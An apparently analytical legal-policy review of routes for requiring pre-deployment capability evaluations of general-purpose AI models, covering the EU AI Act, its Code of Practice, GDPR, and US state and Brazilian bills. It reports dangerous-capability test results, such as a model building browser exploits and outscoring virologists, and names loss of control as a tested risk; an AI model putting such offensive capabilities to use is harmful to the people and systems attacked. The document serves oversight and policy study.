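# Legal routes for requiring pre-deployment capability evaluations of general-purpose AI models

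## What a pre-deployment capability evaluation is, and what a law must specify to require one

A pre-deployment capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The developer or an outside body runs it before anyone beyond the company can use the model. Legislators are concerned with dangerous abilities, such as helping a person build a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into computer systems, or acting outside human control. Large developers began running these tests largely voluntarily, and they publish many of the results. Legislators in the European Union, several US states and Congress have since tried, in quite different ways, to make parts of that practice a legal duty.

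The duty concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models Claude and GPT. A developer trains a single model on a very large amount of data, and that model then drafts contracts, writes software, answers medical questions and runs inside products whose makers the developer may never meet. Much of product safety law starts from intended use. A regulator judging a pacemaker, or a program that ranks job applicants, can ask what it is for and work out what might go wrong in that use. That question has no useful answer for a general-purpose model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the skill that finds a flaw in a program so that its owner can repair it also lets an intruder exploit the flaw. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes alongside it.) Anthropic learned through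 testing, and could not have learned from a statement of the model's purpose, that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

### Capability and misuse

The term "safety evaluation" covers two kinds of test, and a statute that does not distinguish them may require the wrong one. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try hard to elicit the ability. A misuse evaluation measures how much a malicious user could accomplish with the model as released, including its safeguards.

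The Virology Capabilities Test is a capability evaluation made up of questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work on viruses. Its makers also gave the questions to human virologists, who averaged 0.221. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 0.574. On a similar test about human pathogens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models compared beat the experts' score of 31%, and the best reached 61%. For tests like these, Anthropic also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to decline harmful requests, because the ordinary version may refuse questions it could have answered and so score too low.

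A high score does not show that a model would enable someone to build a weapon. Anthropic also asked biologists with doctorates, but no weapons background, to write a full procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. Participants who worked with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, fewer than the groups using earlier models or the internet alone, but nobody produced a complete procedure.

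In a misuse evaluation, the tester tries to get harmful help from the product a customer would receive. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users. With its safeguards off, it built a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts, in a test setting that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Fable 5.1 goes to the general public behind filters that detect risky cybersecurity requests and, on most interfaces, pass them to an older model. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with such tasks than the older model does. Its testers judged the filters extremely hard, though not impossible, to get around.

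So the same weights look alarming on the capability evaluation and much less so on the misuse evaluation, and both results are correct. The misuse result holds only while the safeguards work. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, the capability result is the relevant one. A law that requires only a misuse evaluation will miss that case, but developers get no credit for effective safeguards if the law requires only a capability evaluation.

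### Six things a law must settle

There is wide agreement that developers should assess the risks of their models. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine instruments, including six US state bills, a European code of practice and a set of company commitments, and found some duty to assess risk in every one. But a law that only requires developers to "assess their models before release" leaves open which models it covers, what counts as release, what test to use, who conducts it, what happens if a model does badly, and who enforces the requirements.

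Deciding which models a law should cover is hard because the models worth testing are the dangerous ones, and nobody knows which those are until someone has tested them. Drafters therefore use proxies that a developer can know in advance, usually training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), sometimes together with cost or revenue. The EU sets its compute threshold lower than the US bills do and lets authorities designate smaller models too. A statute must also specify whether models that share weights but have different safeguards, such as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, count as one model or two.

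The event that triggers a duty to test determines whether and when the duty applies to a model. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review that it had never before required for internal use. On 7 April it published the system card and announced that only selected partners would get access. A duty to test before general release would never have applied to Mythos Preview, the model that did most to revive the debate, because Anthropic did not put it on general sale. A duty triggered by any supply outside the company would have applied in April, and one triggered by internal use would have applied in February.

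A law requiring an evaluation must address which dangers developers test for and how thoroughly they test. All the US bills in the CSIS comparison include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most add loss of control over the AI itself, and the EU also adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Thoroughness is harder to specify. If the statute requires only "an evaluation", a developer can comply by testing a copy of the model that refuses half the questions, and report a reassuringly low score. But writing detailed test procedures into the statute is risky because the science of these tests is young.

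A law could assign the evaluation to the developer, an independent firm or the state. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself and brought in outside evaluators for others. A developer has the best access to its own model, but also the strongest motive to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. Legislators have not settled on who should evaluate. According to CSIS, the California and New York bills at one point included clauses requiring outside evaluation but lost them before enactment, whereas Illinois kept one.

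A law must also specify what follows a bad result, which many proposals leave vague. Mythos Preview passed the mark that Anthropic had set in advance as "notable" on the virology questions, and again on two longer virology tasks. The company responded with stronger filters and judged the remaining risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It kept the model off the market mainly because of its hacking ability, and said in a footnote that this decision did not stem from any requirement of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written safety framework. The crossed threshold therefore led to release with safeguards, while the decision to hold the model back was at the company's discretion. Both choices may have been sound, but a drafter can't infer from them what a less careful company would do with the same results, and a statute has to be written with such companies in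 mind.

Finally, a law must make the evaluation requirement enforceable, because developers may not keep voluntary promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. The institute had no legal remedy. A statute has to name an authority, give it the power to demand test records, and set a penalty large enough to matter to a very rich company. The authority also needs staff who can tell a serious test from a perfunctory one.

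### Four legal forms

Legislators can put these elements together in four main ways, which differ chiefly in how much they leave to the developer.

A statute can expressly require developers to test their models, as the EU AI Act does for the most capable ones. The developer then cannot decide that testing is unnecessary. It may still choose the method and interpret the results, unless the statute or a code made under it specifies how to do so. If the law attaches no consequence to a bad result, the developer may release the model anyway.

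A risk-management duty requires the developer to keep risk low or to take reasonable care. It need not mention tests, but it implies them, since a company can hardly show that it has contained a capability it never measured. US senators were discussing such a duty in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a proposed power for the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Because the duty to test is only implied, a developer might argue that its new model differs little from the last one and needs no fresh test. Anthropic already reasons somewhat like this when it skips its most laborious tests for models that do not advance the frontier, on the ground that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible if the developer is careful, but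 under a risk-management duty an official or a court may have to decide whether it was sensible in a particular case, possibly after the harm has happened.

A duty to disclose leaves the developer the most discretion. The company must publish what testing it did, but if it did none, it can comply by truthfully saying so. The final California and New York texts take this approach to outside evaluation, requiring a developer only to disclose whether it used one. Disclosure puts the company on record, so that a false account becomes an offence, and it lets researchers and rivals compare practices. But it relies on embarrassment to change what developers do, so a firm that doesn't mind bad publicity can carry on as before.

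A release gate bars a developer from releasing a model until the model has passed a test or the developer has filed a report or obtained an approval. A filing requirement involves only some paperwork and perhaps a waiting period, while an approval requirement lets an official decide whether the model can be released. If the government instead has a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the government acts. An understaffed agency therefore leads to unchecked releases under a power to block and a backlog under an approval requirement. Even a strict gate may leave the developer free to use the model internally.

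Actual statutes mix these forms. A state law may require a written safety framework, which is risk management, and also require that it be published. A stricter form does not guarantee a better test. An approval requirement based on a badly designed questionnaire would protect the public less than a simple duty to test to a demanding standard.

### From promises to statutes

The modern duty to evaluate models before deployment began as a voluntary commitment. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the signatories undertook to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them,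 to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France. In the extreme, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each company set its own thresholds, decided for itself whether to release a model, and involved outside evaluators only "as appropriate". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

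The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill, S.B. 1047, that September and signed a lighter one, S.B. 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. CSIS concluded that the heaviest US state proposals failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice passed. The early American laws therefore mostly codified what careful developers were already doing. Meanwhile, President Trump ordered a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

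Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed that position within weeks. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a possible executive order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". In May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024. The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* favoured standard tests but objected that compulsory government testing would slow American developers against foreign competitors and could help them shut out open-source ones. Participation under the order issued in June was voluntary. By then Anthropic was already offering the public a model of the same class; the *System Card* (2026) for Claude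 Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June.

Pressure for a binding rule continued after the restriction ended, and some of it now came from the industry. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would include evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The Senate draft with the duty of care would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 4 December there were three federal proposals to set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, singled out Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before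 any release of an advanced model. They observed that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

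## The European Union's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk

A single clause of Article 55 contains the EU AI Act's express duty to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and it sets no deadline for the evaluation. Whether it works as a pre-deployment duty depends on how one reads the surrounding provisions and, in practice, on a voluntary code that most large developers have signed.

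The Act binds "providers", broadly the companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market. Article 2 covers them whatever their home country, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American developer that offers its model in the EU therefore has the same duties as Mistral in Paris.

### Classification and notification

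The evaluation duty covers only models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model qualifies if benchmarks or other technical tools show it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes these capabilities if training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

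Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. Companies plan how much computing power a large training run will use before it starts, so the notice should often arrive while the model is still in training. The Commission would then know that a powerful model is coming before anyone knows what it can do.

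When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. The provider would probably need test results to make this case, so even an exemption from the evaluation duty would require some evaluation. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can request a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must also publish and maintain an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

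### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model or try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reproduces the text online in *Article 55*.

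The clause's requirements that protocols be standardised and reflect the state of the art are in tension. A field needs time to agree on a standardised protocol, but the state of the art in testing these models changes within months. A provider might reasonably wonder whether to use last year's accepted test or this year's better one. The reference to the state of the art at least stops a provider from relying indefinitely on a test that is no longer adequate for its models. The clause is also broad enough to cover both capability and misuse evaluations.

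Article 55(1)(b) also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. A provider that finds a dangerous capability therefore has to act on it, which the evaluation clause alone does not require. But the Act sets no level of remaining risk at which the provider must hold the model back. Two further duties require providers to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

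The definition of systemic risk limits what a provider has to look for. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and able to spread at scale. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A danger that much weaker models already pose to the same extent arguably falls outside the duty.

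### Does the duty apply before release?

A developer could argue that the Act lets it release a model first and test it later. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", and *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points to a similar exclusion in Article 2(8). Read literally, this means that a model in the laboratory is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model, and its developer has no duties under Article 55 until the day of release. Article 54 strengthens the argument. It obliges providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union before placing a model on the market, as the Future of Life Institute explains in an overview of the enforcement rules. The legislature could evidently have set a similar deadline in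 the evaluation clause, but did not.

The main support for a pre-deployment duty is Recital 114, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. It describes the aim as requiring providers to perform the necessary evaluations of a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". This wording is clear, but recitals are not binding on their own, although authorities and courts read the articles in light of them, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it added that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the actual provisions.

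Article 55 does not specify when evaluations must take place, so a court may use the recital to interpret it, although the recital could not impose a deadline that the article ruled out. The risk-management clause also supports evaluation before release, because a provider can hardly mitigate the risks of placing a model on the market if it only looks for them afterwards. The duty to notify the Commission during training would also make little sense if the Act did not regulate models until their release.

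The Commission appears to share this view. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its published answer to a question about its new powers, describes the duty to notify as arising once a provider knows that a model still in development will be among the most advanced. The better reading, therefore, is that a provider must have evaluated its model by the time it first places it on the EU market, so a company that launches an untested model is in breach from the first day. A less careful developer might think the point worth litigating, but a court decision seems unnecessary for careful developers, who test before release anyway.

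Even on this reading, a provider does not need anyone's approval to release its model, and the Act imposes no waiting period between the notice and the launch. The relevant event is the model's first supply on the EU market, so a company could release it elsewhere first. The rules cover only some internal use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, they can apply to models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. When Anthropic gave its own staff access to Mythos Preview in February 2026, that use would not obviously have met this description.

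### The procedure in the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the two clauses from Article 55 into a sequence of steps, since the Article itself does not explain how to organise an evaluation. The chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office led the drafting of the Code, which was published in July 2025.

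The signatory starts by writing a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it must do so before release, and the framework must explain what triggers an evaluation, which risks the company considers, how it will mitigate them and who is responsible. Some of the triggers fall during training, when the company runs lighter tests to see whether the model is approaching a dangerous level. The Code also asks for a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, a deadline that Article 55 does not set.

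Next, the signatory identifies the systemic risks. It must include four for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It must also search for other systemic risks that its model might pose.

The signatory then analyzes each risk, and model evaluations are only one part of that analysis. For biological weapons, for example, the signatory gathers information that does not depend on its model, such as which steps in making a pathogen stop most people who try. It runs evaluations to measure how much the model helps with those steps. It then works out how this help could lead to an attack, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code also requires monitoring after release, because users may find abilities that the testers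 missed, and sets rules on the quality of the tests and on outside evaluators.

After the analysis, the signatory compares its risk estimate with the levels defined in its framework, allowing a margin for error. It may proceed with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or abandon the release. The company itself therefore decides whether a model meets the Code's condition for release. The Code is stricter than the Seoul commitments in one respect, since a signatory must justify its decision to a regulator, but each company still sets its own risk limits.

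The signatory includes the justification in a model report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for finding the remaining risk acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version at once. The AI Office does not approve the report, and may well first read it when the public is already using the model.

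### Signing and not signing

Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed. In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the evaluation procedure.

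A company that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code does not give providers that follow it a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities start from the assumption that a provider obeys the law. Recital 41 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, confirms this by describing codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

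Signatories benefit in practice from how the Commission treats them. It has promised in its guidelines to focus on checking whether they follow the Code and to give them "increased trust", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. Christoph points out that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

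A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", but the Act does not define "adequate". The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains the differences.

That suggestion bears on the main complaint about the Code, that it requires more than the Act does. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures going far beyond the Act's scope. The complaint is partly justified, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risk but not to define acceptable levels of risk in advance or to stop if a model exceeds them. The complaint is weaker on timing, because the Code's requirement for an assessment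 before release closely follows recital 114.

In an opinion of 1 August 2025, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, as reported in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This does not fully answer Meta's objection, since a code can cover everything in a law and still go beyond it. A better reply is that signing is voluntary. But if the Commission judges non-signatories against the Code, a company that refuses to sign may still have to explain why it departs from rules it never accepted.

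The 2026 amendments eased this tension somewhat. They removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, which would have made the Code's procedure compulsory. The amended article still allows the Commission to set common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission cannot easily do this now because it has judged the present Code adequate. If it changed its mind, it might be able to replace the voluntary procedure with a binding one without new legislation.

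### What the AI Office can do

The duties for providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office has had formal powers to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change that date.

The Commission's first power, under Article 91, is to demand from a provider the documents that the Act requires it to keep and any other information the Commission needs. Those documents include the results of the model's evaluation, which Article 53 requires every provider to record, apart from some open-source developers whose models carry no systemic risk. A developer that has skipped its tests will therefore have no results to hand over, and giving a false or misleading answer is itself an offence.

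If the documents leave doubt about compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, allows it to request the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot frustrate a test by running the model very slowly, and may make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing.

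These powers are strong on paper, and they cover the version of a model without safeguards, which matters most for a capability evaluation. They are less suited to testing before release, because the AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives, and it can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding the provider's information insufficient. If a developer files its report on launch day, the Office has no time to complete these steps before release. The notice during training gives the Office a chance to start earlier, if it has the staff to follow up.

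Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider take measures, up to withdrawing or recalling the model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. The article's first limb covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 55. Read literally, it gives the Commission no power to order a provider to carry out a missing evaluation. The Commission can order mitigation, but only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict or withdraw the model where this is necessary and appropriate, and fine the provider for breaching Article 55. The general duty to cooperate with the Commission, in Article 53(3), may partly make up for the missing power to order an evaluation, but this will remain uncertain until a provider contests it.

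The implementing regulation gives the Commission the power that comes closest to a state-controlled release gate. In urgent cases, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. Danger alone is not enough, because the Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight.

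If the Article 55 duty begins only at release, a provider cannot infringe it beforehand, and the Commission would have to wait for the launch before acting on a missing evaluation. If the duty begins earlier, the Commission could step in when it learns that a company is about to launch an untested model. A provider might also dispute the Commission's power to order interim measures. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for fining proceedings, and a ban on release seems to go beyond procedure. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability.

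### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to breaches of the Act, failures to supply information, refusals of access and failures to take measures. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or 7.5 million euros for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such figure. With a lower limit, a developer with something to hide might have found it cheaper to refuse access than to let the AI Office find out what its model could do.

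For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum fine would exceed 9 billion euros by Christoph's estimate. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It first sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Such a penalty may deter a company from skipping its evaluations, but it will come long after the model is released.

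People outside the Commission can also prompt enforcement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model if a simple majority of its members agrees, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National authorities can ask the Commission to act. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, and the Commission has opened a channel for these complaints (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These companies know the model well but may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

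### Enforcement and staffing since August 2026

The European Commission prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials discuss a provider's risk assessment with the company and press for improvements. It held such dialogues during the year before August 2026 and expected them to continue and perhaps intensify, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough. This approach may well improve a developer's tests faster than a lawsuit would, but it is hard for outsiders to judge because Articles 92 and 93 do not oblige the Commission to publish what the parties discuss.

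In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, not the AI Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The investigation concerns harm that had already appeared, and it does not test the duty to evaluate a model beforehand.

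Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. For these models, the evaluation can no longer come before release. The grace period does not cover frontier models released in 2026.

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people for the job. Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since added to the Office's workload by giving it supervision of many AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as systems within very large online platforms.

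The European Commission replies that it has established the structures and competencies it needs to use its powers. It can also bring in independent experts, and the Code assigns most of the testing to developers. But the Commission still has to read each model report and notice when a test was too easy. The legislature seems to have shared some of the critics' concern. In recital 29 of the Digital Omnibus, it urged the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Like recital 114, the recital is non-binding guidance, and it leaves the amount of money to the EU's budget procedure.

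## Reading impact-assessment and risk-management duties to cover general-purpose models

Few legislatures outside the EU have enacted anything like Article 55. Most AI statutes regulate particular uses, such as hiring or lending, and require the companies involved to assess and reduce the harm their software might do. Many refer to foreseeable risks, and some to misuse. A regulator without a law on frontier models might reasonably look for a testing duty in the laws it already enforces.

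An impact-assessment or risk-management duty can be read to require a pre-deployment capability evaluation of a general-purpose model only if it meets four conditions. It must fall on the developer, because usually only the developer has the weights and a version of the model without safeguards. It must attach to the model rather than to a system with a stated purpose, because the assessment would otherwise follow that purpose, and an assessment of a credit-scoring tool would not test its knowledge of virology. It must cover mass-casualty harms, because a thorough study of discrimination can leave out pathogens entirely. Finally, it must require the assessment to be finished before release.

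### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems. According to Recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control.

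Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to manage the system's risks throughout its lifecycle. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must estimate the risks of that use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before placing the system on the market, it must also test it against metrics set in advance.

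The terms "health" and "safety" in Article 9 are broad enough to include an epidemic, and its deadline for testing is clearer than anything in Article 55. The difficulty is that the duty attaches to high-risk systems and falls on their providers. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on Claude, the firm is the provider of the high-risk system and Anthropic is only its supplier. Anthropic would have the duty if it sold the recruitment tool itself.

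Article 27, on fundamental-rights assessments, is much less promising. It binds some deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work), namely public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. A housing office can answer these questions about its own applicants, but Article 27 does not require it to find out whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid, and it has no means of doing so.

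Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley (2026), postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. So even if a regulator persuaded a court to read Article 9 broadly, it could not use the article against a model released in the next twelve months.

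### Data protection assessments

Since 2018, Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, to carry out an impact assessment for any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. A developer that trains a model on text from the web normally processes a great deal of personal data, so it is often a controller. The duty can therefore fall on the developer, which is an advantage over most AI statutes, which place the assessment on the customer.

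If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller has not mitigated, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases. It can also prohibit the processing, a power that few AI laws provide.

The duty attaches to the processing of personal data, and the harm must come from that processing. The "rights and freedoms" it protects arguably include the right to life, and recital 75 mentions physical damage. But a model that helps to make a pathogen endangers people through the virology it can explain, and it could be just as dangerous if its training set contained no personal data. Cyberattacks seem to fit the duty better because they often expose personal data, but another company holds that data, and the attacker is the one who processes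 it unlawfully.

Timing is also a problem, because the controller must complete the assessment before the processing starts. For a developer, that means before training, when there is no model to test. Article 35 does require a review when the risk changes, and release might count as a new processing operation. A regulator could therefore probably ask for a second assessment at release.

The GDPR does support one kind of capability evaluation, which tests whether personal data can be extracted from a model. Models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised authorities to consider how well a model resists attacks that try to extract them. A developer that wants to treat its model as anonymous therefore has good reason to run those attacks itself. The Digital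 Omnibus has not altered this. Its main change on data protection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), was to widen the legal basis for processing data to detect bias.

### Colorado's repealed assessment duty

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI. It required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care. Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a consumer, such as one about a job, a loan or housing.

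The developer's duty of care covered only algorithmic discrimination arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of the system, so it offered no route to requiring capability evaluations. It did not cover use by a hacker, which is neither intended nor contracted. The Act also excluded chatbots that answer questions under a policy prohibiting harmful content, unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision. Most general-purpose assistants would have fit that description of a chatbot.

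The duties never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions and applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. It drops the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Companies still have to inform consumers and keep records, but a lender's records of how it used a tool don't show whether the underlying model has dangerous capabilities.

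### Brazil's Bill 2338

Brazil's bill comes closest to a usable text, although it is not yet law. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) describes a timetable for a Chamber vote on 27 May 2026. The deputies missed that date because they disagreed over the text and elections were approaching. Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reports that in June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made progress conditional on an agreement with the Senate. The bill was apparently still in the Chamber in early November, when Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) described its stage there.

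The bill's central instrument is the algorithmic impact assessment. The Senate's rapporteur, Gomes, set out the clause in a draft of early December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*. Article 25 requires the assessment of the developer or deployer that puts a system on the market, whenever the system "or its use" is high-risk. The assessment must at least weigh risks and benefits to fundamental rights, and describe measures to reduce the risks and how well they work. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), an analysis for the research group Data Privacy Brasil, states that the assessment must come before the system goes on the market and address the specific context.

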